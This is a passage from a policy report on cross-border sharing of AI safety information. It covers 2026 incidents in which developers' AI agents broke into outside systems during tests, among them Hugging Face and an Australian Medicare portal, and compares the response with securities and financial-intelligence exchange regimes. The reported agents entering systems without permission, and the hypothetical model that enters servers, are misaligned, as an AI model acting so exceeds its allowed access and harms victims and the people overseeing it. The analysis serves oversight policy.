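If both answers are no, the institute shares the information with the whole network. If either answer is yes, it doesn't, although it might still tell a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case.

| Tier | What Thurnherr puts in it |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of incidents |
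| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Early research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed test methods; results from tests after release; results from tests before release, if shared afterwards |
| "High Trust": do not share with the network by default | Results shared before release; access to unreleased models; secret details of a model; detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

The network's published work since then, including the testing guidance, has mostly stayed in the first tier. The Canadian institute suggests that evaluators could sometimes go further and securely send even jailbreak methods to trusted parties that help make models safer, such as the network's members. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share them, because a leaked method could help an attacker. The Canadian position is more useful to a foreign institute that wants to check whether a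 model sold in its own country has the same weakness, but it depends on every recipient having good security.

### A result obtained before release

An institute might test the large model in the hypothetical during its seven months of internal use and find that it tends to enter servers without permission. Under Thurnherr's scheme, the institute shouldn't tell the network yet, because even the model's existence may be a commercial secret. Once the model is on sale, the finding moves into the middle tier, and the institute can consider sharing it.

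The release date is a sensible dividing line for the first question, because release makes the model's existence public. It matters much less for the second. A description of a working attack is more dangerous after release, when many people can use the model, and becomes safer only when the developer has fixed the weakness. Thurnherr does take detail into account, and recommends finer categories.

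The dividing line is also unclear for derivative models. In the hypothetical, the company sells only a smaller version and may never release the large model. A literal reading of the scheme would keep the large model's results in the top tier indefinitely, even while people in forty countries use a product derived from it. An institute should treat the sale of a derivative model as a reason to look at the earlier results again.

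The institute could also share only part of a result, in a short notice that identifies the model, its known derivatives, the version tested and the type of problem. The institute and the developer would keep the method of attack confidential until the problem is fixed. About the problem itself, the institute might disclose only that the model entered systems without permission during a test, which would be enough for a bank's supervisor to ask better questions. The institute could obtain the developer's consent to such notices in the original testing agreement, before either side knows the results. If it waits until it has found something embarrassing, the developer has more reason to refuse.

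An institute can release some results early without destroying a company's trust. AISI published its assessment of the Mythos preview without waiting for a general release. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the assessment made other countries interested in AISI's work. But Anthropic had already announced that model, so the case is little evidence about models whose existence is still secret.

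### What changes when an authority can compel disclosure

Thurnherr's caution depends partly on the companies' freedom to stop cooperating. She acknowledges that good relations with them may matter less if the British and American institutes gain powers to compel disclosure. The new American state laws send companies' reports to state offices rather than to the institutes, so neither institute has gained such powers, and companies can still stop cooperating with both.

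Another weakened premise is Thurnherr's expectation that both institutes would have privileged access because frontier companies were based in their countries. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American, as are OpenAI and Anthropic. The events of September 2026 showed that AISI can lose access even when it has kept the companies' trust, because the American government can ask them to withhold a model. An institute in that position has to consider how both the company and the American government will react if it shares information.

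Companies can't lawfully ignore demands from the EU's AI Office, so the risk of losing voluntary cooperation is a weaker reason for the Office to keep a result from other governments. It still has a legal duty of confidentiality, and shared information could still leak. AISI probably doesn't qualify to receive confidential information under the AI Act, so it might be able to send the AI Office a result but not receive a confidential file in return.

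The AI Office's powers could also make companies more cautious with the other institutes. A company that voluntarily gives AISI an unreleased model may object if a bad result goes to an authority that can fine it. AISI could reduce this problem with a use limitation, sending the result on condition that the AI Office uses it only to protect people from the model and not as evidence for a fine. The AI Office could still use its own powers to ask the company for information. But the company might reasonably suspect that the Office knew what to ask for because of AISI's warning, so AISI should explain this possibility before accepting the model.

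## How governments learned of the 2026 incidents

In three cases in 2026, AI models broke into outsiders' computer systems while their developers were training or testing them. The cases show how information reaches governments when they have no shared record of models. Only one case, the breach of an Australian Medicare portal, is publicly documented in detail. The Australian government heard nothing about that breach for almost twelve weeks.

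| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | From April | 19 June |
| Developer's discovery | 20 July | Unclear | By 12 August |
| First known notice to any government | Unclear | Unclear | 10 September |
| Notice to the affected government | Unclear | Unclear | 10 September |
| Publication | 16 July by the victim; 26 August for OpenAI's technical report | 30 July | Late September |

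### Hugging Face and the Anthropic tests

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cyber skills. METR counted about 1,200 agents in the test, of which about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

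OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover its part in it, and another 37 days to publish the report. The victim had told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI discovered its part. During those four days, a regulator could have read about the attack but probably could not have found out whose model was behind it.

Neither company appears to have published the date it first told a government. Both are American, so a warning about the attack itself did not have to cross a border to reach the victim's government. But people all over the world use Hugging Face, so their governments also had an interest in knowing.

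Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests went back to April and that harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. If the earliest breach happened in April, the public learned of it 91 to 120 days later.

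It is less clear how long Anthropic knew about the three breaches before publishing them. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, later said the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the Hugging Face attack, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. If that review uncovered the breaches, Anthropic published them within about two weeks of finding them, much faster than OpenAI did in Australia. Anthropic does not appear to have said which governments it told, or when. The 15 systems may have been in several countries, and a government can't help the owners unless it knows who they are.

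### Ninety-two days in the Medicare case

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 23 November, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach at a senator's request. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time. Some other accounts date the breach to 18 June, probably because of the time difference.

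| Date | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, enters the statistics portal and retrieves non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency, and takes the portal offline | 88 |
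| 17 September | The agency briefs its minister's advisers | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach | 92 |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | At least 96 |

OpenAI did not record the Medicare breach for the first 54 days. It found the breach only in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after its agents' attack on Hugging Face came to light, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, the Medicare breach might have gone unnoticed in OpenAI's logs for much longer.

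OpenAI then knew about the breach for at least 29 days before telling Australia. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI learnt of it in August, so the wait was at most 40 days. A 72-hour deadline like the one New York and Illinois will apply to critical safety incidents would have required notice by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before the email. But a deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not shorten the 54 days before discovery. To shorten that period, a government would have to make companies monitor their agents as they run.

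The other nine days passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI had emailed a public address for reporting security problems, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. After a weekend, staff checked that the weakness was real. They rated the impact as "low" because they had no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Each step was fairly reasonable, but the AI Safety Institute heard nothing until the ninth day. Even then, a member of the minister's staff suggested telling the institute partly because "we will get asked when they were advised".

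Services Australia reasonably treated the breach as a cyber security problem. An AI institute would have asked other questions, such as whether the same model was still running and whether institutes abroad had seen it do anything similar. The company needed an emergency contact for the government, whereas McKernon and colleagues' registry would have recorded emergency contacts for each company.

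The agency also wanted to control publication. On 18 September, the minister's office read in the news that OpenAI planned to publish some incidents within six business days and others within twelve. Garrett McDonald, who was in charge of the agency's cyber security, said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. The portal had already been offline for three days, so the request could no longer be justified by a weakness that was open to attack. Secrecy still gave the staff time to finish checking their logs, but it left other governments uninformed.

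The agent was running without the usual safeguards of a public product. The breach resembles the server incident in the hypothetical case, except that this server was already in another country. A host authority may therefore need information about a model long before it is sold there, and perhaps even if it never is. A registry that creates an entry when a model is released would have had no information to send to Australia.

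### The evidence to the Australian inquiry

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a joint parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable". Kwon confirmed that OpenAI's agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

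Kwon gave two reasons for the delay. OpenAI wanted to understand more facts before contacting anyone, and its staff saw the breach as a technical matter for technical counterparts. He accepted that neither reason was good enough and said that OpenAI would now notify the people affected even if it had only partial information. The affected government depended on OpenAI to learn of the breach, which Kwon agreed "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent the email.

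OpenAI had also changed its monitoring. Kwon said that an alarm now goes off during training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not, and that this had let OpenAI alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for Medicare. This is a large improvement if it lasts, but the evidence is a single case, reported by the company itself in the week before its executive had to appear before a parliamentary committee.

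OpenAI was still searching for older incidents in its agents' tests, going back to November 2025. The review used around 7,000 processors to work through about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI had already notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Kwon said OpenAI knew of no further Australian cases, and Orr said Anthropic had looked for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none. The committee could not easily check either statement, because the companies hold the logs.

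No findings from the committee appear to be public. According to an early ministerial briefing, the breach had no regulatory implications. The government has set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and is considering whether the hack broke Australian law. It plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

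### Whether any authority warned another

There is no public sign that any government warned Australia about the Medicare breach, and it is unclear whether an American authority knew of it before 10 September. If none did, the failure was entirely the company's. An authority that did know either kept quiet or sent a warning that has stayed secret. A secret warning to Services Australia is unlikely, because the released documents show that its staff spent several days establishing that the email described a real weakness.

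An American authority that knew of the breach may have had no duty to pass the information on. California's law does not list foreign authorities among those who may receive incident reports, and the breach was probably not serious enough to count as a critical safety incident. The EU's AI Act permits sharing abroad but does not require it. Intelligence and cyber security agencies have more freedom to warn their counterparts, and the United States and Australia both belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so a lack of legal power probably does not fully explain the silence.

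Australia had information that other governments could have used. ASD knew by 15 September that an OpenAI agent had entered a government system. The weakness was in Australia's own portal, so Australia could have warned others without revealing any of OpenAI's secrets. It had also agreed with Britain in May to exchange information on emerging AI risks. It isn't public whether ASD or anyone else warned a foreign government before Albanese's announcement.

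Most of the known cross-border warnings came from OpenAI, in its notices to those 100 or more organisations. A developer can match an intrusion to its own logs and write to the victim directly, but each victim sees only its own notice. A government with copies of all the notices could look for a pattern and ask about organisations missing from the list, but no government is publicly known to have them.

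The Medicare breach happened 22 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If OpenAI had noticed the breach that day and tightened its controls, or if a regulator had told it to tighten them, the later attack might have been smaller or might not have happened. But the two incidents may have had different causes, in which case an early warning would have helped less.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

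Two international declarations followed in the autumn. The Finnish and Norwegian leaders launched the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. In it, 22 political leaders ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Hindustan Times notes that the call does not create the institution or set the thresholds.

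Albanese was one of the 22 who signed the call, which appeared two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach and before he told the public about it. This was not necessarily hypocritical, since his government was still investigating and he may have agreed to sign earlier. But the call required so little that a leader could endorse shared reporting while his own government had not shared an incident of its own.

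The second declaration is the Paris Declaration of 9 November, which France calls the Paris Call. It covers information exchange among companies, among governments, and between the two. It also extends to "precursor signals of serious harm", which could include near misses. A scheme limited to serious incidents might have left out the Medicare breach, which Services Australia rated as low in impact.

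| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 22 political leaders, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and the European Commission | Nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan; nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Notable absences | United States, China, Britain, France | United States, China, Australia, Google, Meta |
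| Incident sharing | Asks governments to develop shared reporting | Recognises the value of timely sharing; will explore a cooperation mechanism |
| Public repository | None | Could hold risk assessments, stress-test results, test protocols and benchmarking tools |

The official copies of the Paris Call differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The list published on Government.nl a day later adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The text was open to new endorsements, and ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the leaders of all three added countries took part in the meeting, so those countries probably signed after the first list came out. It is unclear why Sakana AI was left out. The Élysée's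 *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the urgent priorities, a word missing from the Canadian copy.

The planned repository of non-sensitive findings would help regulators in countries that have no institute. A standard format would let them compare models, which is difficult when every company describes risks in its own way. The signatories have not said who will run the repository, when it will open or whether each entry must name the exact version tested.

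Developers that signed also promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They did not promise to tell governments which models they are training or using internally. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers, who may be their only source on an internal incident that the company has not reported.

### Starting with voluntary promises

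CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Paris Call is too weak. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it sets no shared limits on risk. BetaKit questions how effective it can be without the United States and China. Martin-Bariteau argues in Global News that voluntary standards for the AI industry have already failed. The Medicare case supports him, since OpenAI was free to decide when to tell Australia and decided badly. Kwon said the company had been trying to work out a standard for its own voluntary actions.

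The Paris Call would not have prevented this delay. OpenAI has signed it, but the American and Australian governments have not. Even if both had signed, OpenAI would not have missed any deadline in the text by waiting until September.

There is still a reasonable case for starting with voluntary sharing. Governments do not yet agree on what an AI incident is, and legislators working in a hurry could copy the narrow American definitions, which would probably have missed the Medicare breach. Voluntary reports would show them what a definition has to cover. Governments can also name a contact, agree on a form and practise an exchange within weeks, while Australia's legislation will not arrive before 2027. Some governments that would refuse a binding agreement may also accept a voluntary one. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, joined the Paris discussions even though his country did not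 sign.

These arguments work well for contacts, forms and definitions, where nobody gains much by cheating. They are much weaker for the reports themselves, because the incidents a foreign government most needs to hear about often embarrass the company. OpenAI says it would support mandatory reporting because a law would set "clear expectations", so at least one large developer is not asking governments to wait. Neither declaration sets a date for deciding whether voluntary reporting has worked.

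## Securities regulators and financial intelligence units

Governments had no routine way to warn one another about the AI incidents of 2026. Two kinds of financial agency have long had routine ways to get confidential files from abroad: securities regulators, which police trading in shares and similar investments, and financial intelligence units (FIUs), which collect banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Both usually share information about one case at a time, whereas bank supervisors also pool data. Securities regulators mostly exchange evidence they can use to punish someone, while FIUs mostly exchange leads for investigators.

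### Why bilateral agreements fell short

The members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets. Before 2002, they relied on bilateral MoUs. Some countries had complicated networks of these, which IOSCO (2022) described as cumbersome to use without an overarching framework. Connecting every pair among 130 regulators would take 8,385 agreements (130 × 129 / 2), each with its own terms. An official following money through three countries might have to satisfy three sets of rules, and a fraudster could choose a country with no agreement.

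IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002) gave every signatory the same terms and left the older agreements in place. *Investigatory assistance and exchange of information*, published by Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission, still lists a 1994 MoU with Indonesia and a 1997 MoU with Italy alongside the multilateral memorandum. For Iran and Jamaica, it lists only the multilateral one.

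The memorandum states that it creates no legally binding obligations and does not override national law. But each signatory also declares that no secrecy law in its country should prevent it from collecting the information and sharing it. The legal gateway therefore has to exist before a regulator signs, and IOSCO checks that it does rather than relying on the regulator's declaration.

### Checking an applicant's legal powers

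An applicant answers nine questions and attaches the laws that support each answer. It has to show:

1. that it can obtain records of trades, the related bank and brokerage accounts, and the people who really own or control a company
2. that it can take statements from people
3. that it can give all of this, and its own files, to foreign authorities
4. that it can do so for every subject the memorandum covers, from insider dealing to the licensing of brokers
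5. that it can help even when it has no interest of its own in the case
6. that firms have to keep the records, and for how long
7. whether any secrecy or blocking law stands in the way
8. whether its laws restrict what a foreign authority may do with the information
9. that it can keep foreign requests and foreign information confidential

The fifth question matters because many regulators can use their powers only to enforce their own country's law. Such a regulator might have full powers over a local broker but be unable to question that broker about a crime committed on a foreign exchange.

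IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the application procedure. The secretariat first checks that the application is complete. One of seven verification teams, made up of officials from other members, then goes through the answers with the applicant and writes a report. A screening group reviews the report and makes a recommendation to three senior chairs, who decide. The applicant sees the draft report, can ask for a hearing before a negative decision, and can ask IOSCO's board to review the decision afterwards. An average application takes several months.

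The teams check only whether the law gives the applicant these powers, not whether it uses them, has enough staff or responds to requests. IOSCO also admits that the reviewers are not experts in each applicant's legislation, so they depend on the applicant to explain it fully and honestly. Even so, no AI arrangement requires nearly as much of its members. None of the AI agreements of 2026 required a signatory to show that its officials could lawfully send a confidential file abroad.

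### What happens to applicants that fail

A regulator without the necessary powers can't sign, but IOSCO tells it exactly which provisions it can't meet. If the applicant commits to seeking new legislation, IOSCO places it on a separate list, Appendix B, which is public unless the applicant prefers otherwise. Once the law has changed, the regulator applies again and goes through the same checks. The screening group will also assess draft legislation on request, so a government can find out whether a bill is good enough before passing it.

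South Korea's securities regulator went through this process. IOSCO assessed it, found gaps in its powers and put it on Appendix B. South Korea then changed its legal system, a new assessment found the gaps closed, and the regulator became a full signatory in 2010, according to IOSCO's announcement as reprinted by DerivSource. The announcement doesn't specify which laws changed, and South Korea may have wanted some of the changes anyway. But the regulator could at least show its legislature a specific list of what was missing, drawn up by foreign officials with no stake in Korean politics.

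IOSCO also pressed its members to sign, setting a goal in 2005 for all eligible members to sign or commit to signing. By January 2010, 96% of the 115 eligible members had done so, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Completes Global Framework To Fight Against Cross-Border Market Abuse* (2010). IOSCO later began to restrict opportunities for members that had not signed, according to Investment Executive's *IOSCO fight against financial misconduct gains another ally*. Signing is now a condition of full membership. At the end of 2024, only seven ordinary members had not signed, and six of those were on Appendix B.

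### An insider-trading request from drafting to court

Suppose someone buys a large number of shares in an Italian company through a Japanese broker, two days before a takeover bid doubles their price. The Italian regulator needs to know who gave the order, but it can see only the purchase on its exchange and the broker's name.

The Italian official starts by filling in IOSCO's standard form with the facts and a chronology, the laws the buyer may have broken and how, the documents needed and the period they should cover, and anything that would help find them, such as an account number. The official also explains how the information would help the investigation, whether the collection needs special care (the official may not want the buyer to find out), and when they would like a reply. In an emergency, the official can telephone first and send the signed request afterwards.

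The Japanese regulator may refuse on four grounds:

- The request would require it to break Japanese law.
- Japan has already begun criminal proceedings against the same person on the same facts, or has already imposed a final punishment on the same charges. The Italian regulator can overcome this objection by showing that it seeks a different kind of sanction.
- The request doesn't comply with the memorandum.
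- Helping would be against the public interest or an essential national interest.

The last ground is broad enough to cover almost anything a government feels strongly about. A regulator that refuses a request must give its reasons and consult the regulator that made it. It can't refuse on the ground that the conduct would have been legal in its own country.

If the Japanese regulator agrees to the request, it sends the records it has and orders the broker and the bank to produce the rest. These should show who holds the account, the time and price of the trade, and where the money came from and where it went. If a company holds the account, the regulator also looks for the people behind it. It can also question the buyer under Japanese procedures. An Italian official may attend if Japanese law allows it, and can suggest questions. The memorandum gives the buyer no right to challenge the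 request, although Japanese law might.

The Italian regulator may then use the material for the purpose stated in its request and for others within the same general framework. These purposes include civil or administrative proceedings and helping with a criminal prosecution, even if the hearings are public. The regulator therefore needs no further permission from Japan to take the bank records to court. The memorandum can't guarantee that the court will accept the material, because an Italian judge applies Italian rules of evidence, even to a statement that officials took under Japanese rules.

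Any use outside this framework requires the originator's consent. If the bank records suggest that the buyer also evaded Italian taxes, for example, the Italian regulator would probably have to ask the Japanese regulator before passing them to the tax office. Combining use limitation with originator consent is practical because the sender approves predictable uses in advance and has to be asked only about unexpected ones.

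Under their memorandum, the Italian and Japanese regulators keep both the request and the documents confidential. If a court or anyone else with a legal right to the material demands it, the Italian regulator must tell the Japanese one before complying, and must claim any exemptions the law offers. Either regulator can leave the memorandum with 30 days' notice, but it must still keep everything it has already received confidential.

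All of this starts with a request, but under the memorandum signatories should also make "all reasonable efforts" to send useful information without one. It gives no guidance on how a regulator should recognise what would be useful abroad. In 2024, more than twenty years after the memorandum began, IOSCO's screening group wrote a paper on good practice for unprompted help, which suggests that this provision needed some attention.

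### What the 2016 memorandum added

By 2016, the powers in the original memorandum had begun to look dated. A regulator could qualify, for instance, if it could take statements only from people willing to give them. IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2016) begins by saying that enforcement has to evolve with technology and society. IOSCO's *EMMoU Frequently Asked Questions* calls the additional powers "ACFIT" and explains that IOSCO screens applicants for these as well. According to SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU*, signatories can:

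- obtain and share auditors' working papers
- compel people to attend an interview
- give guidance on freezing assets
- obtain and share internet records
- obtain and share telephone records

In the Italian case, the bank records would show who bought the shares but not why. Telephone records could show that the buyer had spoken to a director of the company the evening before, and such contact is often the hardest part of an insider-trading case to prove. A freeze could stop the buyer from moving the profit during the case.

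The original memorandum stays in force for as long as anyone wants to use it, though IOSCO hopes that every signatory will eventually move to the enhanced one. Progress has been slow since IOSCO began accepting applications in April 2017. Kenya, Malaysia and Spain joined in May 2025, bringing the total to 30, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. The original had 67 signatories after a similar period, as Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross border market misconduct* reported in 2010.

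Pressure from IOSCO may explain part of the difference, since its *Resolution on the Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2016) imposed no sanctions on members that kept the older text. The new powers are also harder to obtain, because legislatures tend to be more cautious about telephone records than about brokerage records. A regulator may also feel that the old memorandum already gives it most of what it needs. IOSCO set up a working group to find out why members were applying more slowly than it had expected.

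### More requests, but not necessarily better enforcement

Use of the memorandum has grown greatly. The table's figures come from IOSCO's releases, its annual report for 2024 and its workplan for 2026, except for the 2010 figure, which is from Investment Executive, and the 2012 figure, which is from Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU ten years of enhancing cross border enforcement cooperation*.

| Year | Signatories | Exchanges during the year |
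|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 8 | Not given |
| 2003 | Not given | 56 |
| 2006 | Not given | 526 |
| 2010 | 67 | Not given |
| 2012 | 86 | Not given |
| 2021 | Not given | 5,532 |
| 2022 | 129 | Not given |
| 2024 | 130 | 6,359 |
| 2026 | 131 | Not given |

IOSCO calls these both "requests" and "exchanges of information", and Mondo Visione gives 520 instead of 526 for 2006. The 2024 figure also covers the enhanced memorandum. These differences don't change the overall trend. From 2021 to 2024, the number of exchanges rose by about 15% while the number of signatories stayed almost the same, so new members can explain little of the growth in that period.

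These figures are good evidence that regulators find the memorandum useful, and that a non-binding text can support thousands of exchanges of confidential information each year. They are much weaker evidence about enforcement, because a complicated investigation may need twenty requests and still end without a charge. The count doesn't show how many replies were late, incomplete or useless. It could even rise because poor replies made officials ask again, or because cross-border fraud increased. IOSCO says in its annual report that the memoranda have been key to successful cases around the world, but it gives no figures for convictions, fines or recovered assets. A fairer test would compare the outcomes of similar investigations with and without foreign help, but no such comparison appears to exist.

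### What financial intelligence units do

Banks in most countries have to report transactions that they suspect involve criminal money, and other businesses, such as casinos or law firms, may have to do so too. A financial intelligence unit (FIU) is the central national authority that receives these reports, analyses them and passes the results to the police, prosecutors or other authorities. Some FIUs are administrative offices, while others belong to the police or the judiciary.

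A report to an FIU states only a suspicion. In the insider-trading example, the buyer's bank in Japan might have found it odd that a customer with a modest salary received a large transfer and spent it all on shares in one foreign company. There could be an innocent explanation, such as an inheritance. The FIU adds what it can find in tax, company and police records, then decides whether anyone should look further.

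FIUs began working together informally in 1995 at a meeting in the Egmont-Arenberg Palace in Brussels, which gave the Egmont Group its name. Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange* puts the membership at 186. Members exchanged information 22,538 times in 2017, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Global exchange*. The group had 156 members at the time, so each FIU averaged about 144 exchanges, roughly three times the average for a securities regulator in 2024. The two bodies may count exchanges differently, but leads would be expected to outnumber cases.

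To join the Egmont Group, an FIU must fit the group's definition of an FIU and accept the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the rules against money laundering. The heads of the existing member FIUs must also endorse it. Other members sponsor the applicant and help it prepare. Membership belongs to the FIU rather than the country, so when Germany moved its unit into the customs service in 2017, the heads had to endorse the new one.

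### How the Egmont Group governs exchange

The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) are binding on members, and a serious breach leads to a compliance procedure. More detailed advice, such as the group's *Operational Guidance for FIU Activities and the Exchange of Information* (2024), is not binding. But most sentences in the Principles use "should" to describe what FIUs are to do, so a breach is probably difficult to prove in a single case.

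An FIU that requests information has to describe the case, its link to the other country and the intended use. The request should be no broader than necessary. An FIU shouldn't send the same request to a long list of countries unless it can explain the link to each one. The receiving FIU should search its own country's records as it would for a domestic case and send everything it finds, subject to any restrictions that either side imposes. The principles encourage the receiving FIU to send at least a partial or negative answer within 30 business days. If the request is urgent, it should do its best to meet the deadline in the request.

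FIUs should also send information unprompted. In the example, the Japanese FIU could tell the Italian one about the unusual share purchase before anyone in Italy had noticed it. The Italian FIU doesn't have to reply, but if the tip leads to a successful investigation or prosecution, it should try to tell the Japanese FIU how useful the tip was. This feedback, which IOSCO's memorandum doesn't provide for, gives the sender some idea of what is worth sending.

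FIUs have narrower grounds for refusing a request than IOSCO's rules allow. An FIU shouldn't refuse because a case also concerns taxes, because bank secrecy rules apply, or because the other FIU is part of the police and it is not. It may refuse if the other FIU can't protect the information, gives nothing in return or has repeatedly cooperated badly. It has to justify any refusal.

Originator consent is stricter for FIUs, because they exchange suspicions about people who may have done nothing wrong. The recipient may use the information only for the agreed purpose, and needs permission before passing it to another authority or using it in a prosecution. This could stop a lead from reaching anyone able to act on it, so the members changed the rule in 2022. An FIU should now consent promptly unless it has one of a few specified reasons not to, and it has to explain a refusal. If the FIU doesn't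 explicitly refuse, the recipient may assume it can share the reply with the authorities named in its request.

Members exchange all of this through the Egmont Secure Web, a protected network for authorised staff, or another network at least as secure. If other national agencies have direct access to an FIU's database, the FIU must keep foreign information separate so that those agencies can see it only with the sender's consent.

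### The suspension of Nigeria

On 5 July 2017, the heads of the Egmont Group's member FIUs suspended Nigeria's unit by consensus, for two reasons (Egmont Group, 2017). The Nigerian FIU had repeatedly failed to address concerns about how it protected confidential information, including information from foreign FIUs. The members also doubted that it was independent of the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, the national anti-corruption agency that it was part of. The suspension excluded Nigeria from all the group's events and activities until it corrected these problems.

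Egmont's statement doesn't mention a particular leak. Nairametrics' *Egmont Group lifts suspension on Nigeria* (2018) reported that the group had accused Nigeria of constantly leaking sensitive intelligence to the media. The EFCC disagreed, saying in *Magu Inaugurates Committee to Reposition NFIU* that the suspension was largely about the unit's autonomy. The EFCC had reason to prefer this explanation, since it would otherwise have been a suspect in the leaks. But the two problems are closely connected, because when an FIU sits inside an enforcement agency, investigators can easily get hold of a foreign tip that the sender meant only for analysts.

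TheCable's *Nigeria has 'failed to address' issues behind suspension from Egmont group* reported that Nigeria could face expulsion in January 2018, that its senate had resolved to make the FIU autonomous by law, and that the FATF had criticised the lack of progress. Nigeria then changed its legislation, and the members lifted the suspension in September 2018, after almost fifteen months, according to Egmont Group (2018). At the same meeting, they suspended El Salvador because they couldn't be sure that its FIU was independent.

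The threat evidently mattered to Nigeria, since it passed a law so that it could return. But suspension is a blunt punishment, because other countries lose a partner and criminals who move money through the suspended country face less scrutiny. The new law also doesn't prove that the leaks stopped. The members judged Nigeria's legal position, and outsiders can't easily tell what happened to confidential information afterwards. Nigeria probably wasn't the only country with this problem. Egmont Group (2024) again stressed mutual trust and the protection of confidential information in its chair's statement about Colombia's FIU.

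IOSCO has a longer list of penalties. If a signatory becomes unwilling or unable to cooperate, the other signatories can recommend that it be given time to comply, undergo a full peer review, be named publicly, or be suspended or removed. This range makes sense because a regulator with a backlog deserves different treatment from one that sells secrets.

### Slow and poor replies

Neither IOSCO nor the Egmont Group appears to publish how long its members take to reply or how useful their replies are. The FATF assesses how well countries cooperate internationally, but its ratings also cover courts, police and supervisors, so they are a poor measure of how quickly a particular FIU replies.

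The two bodies' rules give some indirect evidence of where the difficulties lie. Egmont's 2022 change to the rules on consent came out of a project on obstacles to information exchange, so members had presumably been refusing too many requests or leaving them unanswered. The warnings against vague requests and long distribution lists suggest that some FIUs send more requests than others can handle. IOSCO's Compliance Handbook, which came into effect in October 2024, sets time limits for dealing with signatories that don't meet their obligations and created a group to make the first decision in each case. IOSCO probably introduced these measures because some signatories weren't replying promptly or in full.

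Every request and reply has a date, so both bodies could publish median reply times without revealing anything about individual cases. Some members might find the figures embarrassing, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether members usually meet the 30-day guideline.

### Evidence for a case and intelligence for leads

The differences between the two systems follow largely from what each exchanges.

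| | IOSCO's 2002 memorandum | Egmont Group's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Typical content | Trading and bank records, statements | Suspicions and analysis of them |
| Legal force | Not binding | Binding on members |
| Use in court | Allowed if it fits the request | Only with the sender's consent |
| Time for a reply | Whatever the request proposes | At least a partial answer within 30 business days, if possible |
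| Unprompted sharing | All reasonable efforts | Encouraged, with feedback on success |

Evidence has to be complete and reliable, because a defence lawyer will attack it, and the sender has to accept that it may become public. A lead can be useful even if it is incomplete or wrong, as long as it stays among people who know how uncertain it is. A lead can also help a regulator find evidence. In the insider-trading case, the Japanese FIU could tell the Italians which account to look at. The Italian regulator could then ask its Japanese counterpart for that account's records and use them in court without needing to present the tip.

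### Which AI information resembles evidence

In the hypothetical case, the supervisor of the bank that was broken into would want the model's documentation, the developer's report of the earlier incident, its test results and the relevant logs. These documents already exist and concern an identified event, and the supervisor may need them to impose a fine or defend one in court. A request like the Italian one would suit this purpose well.

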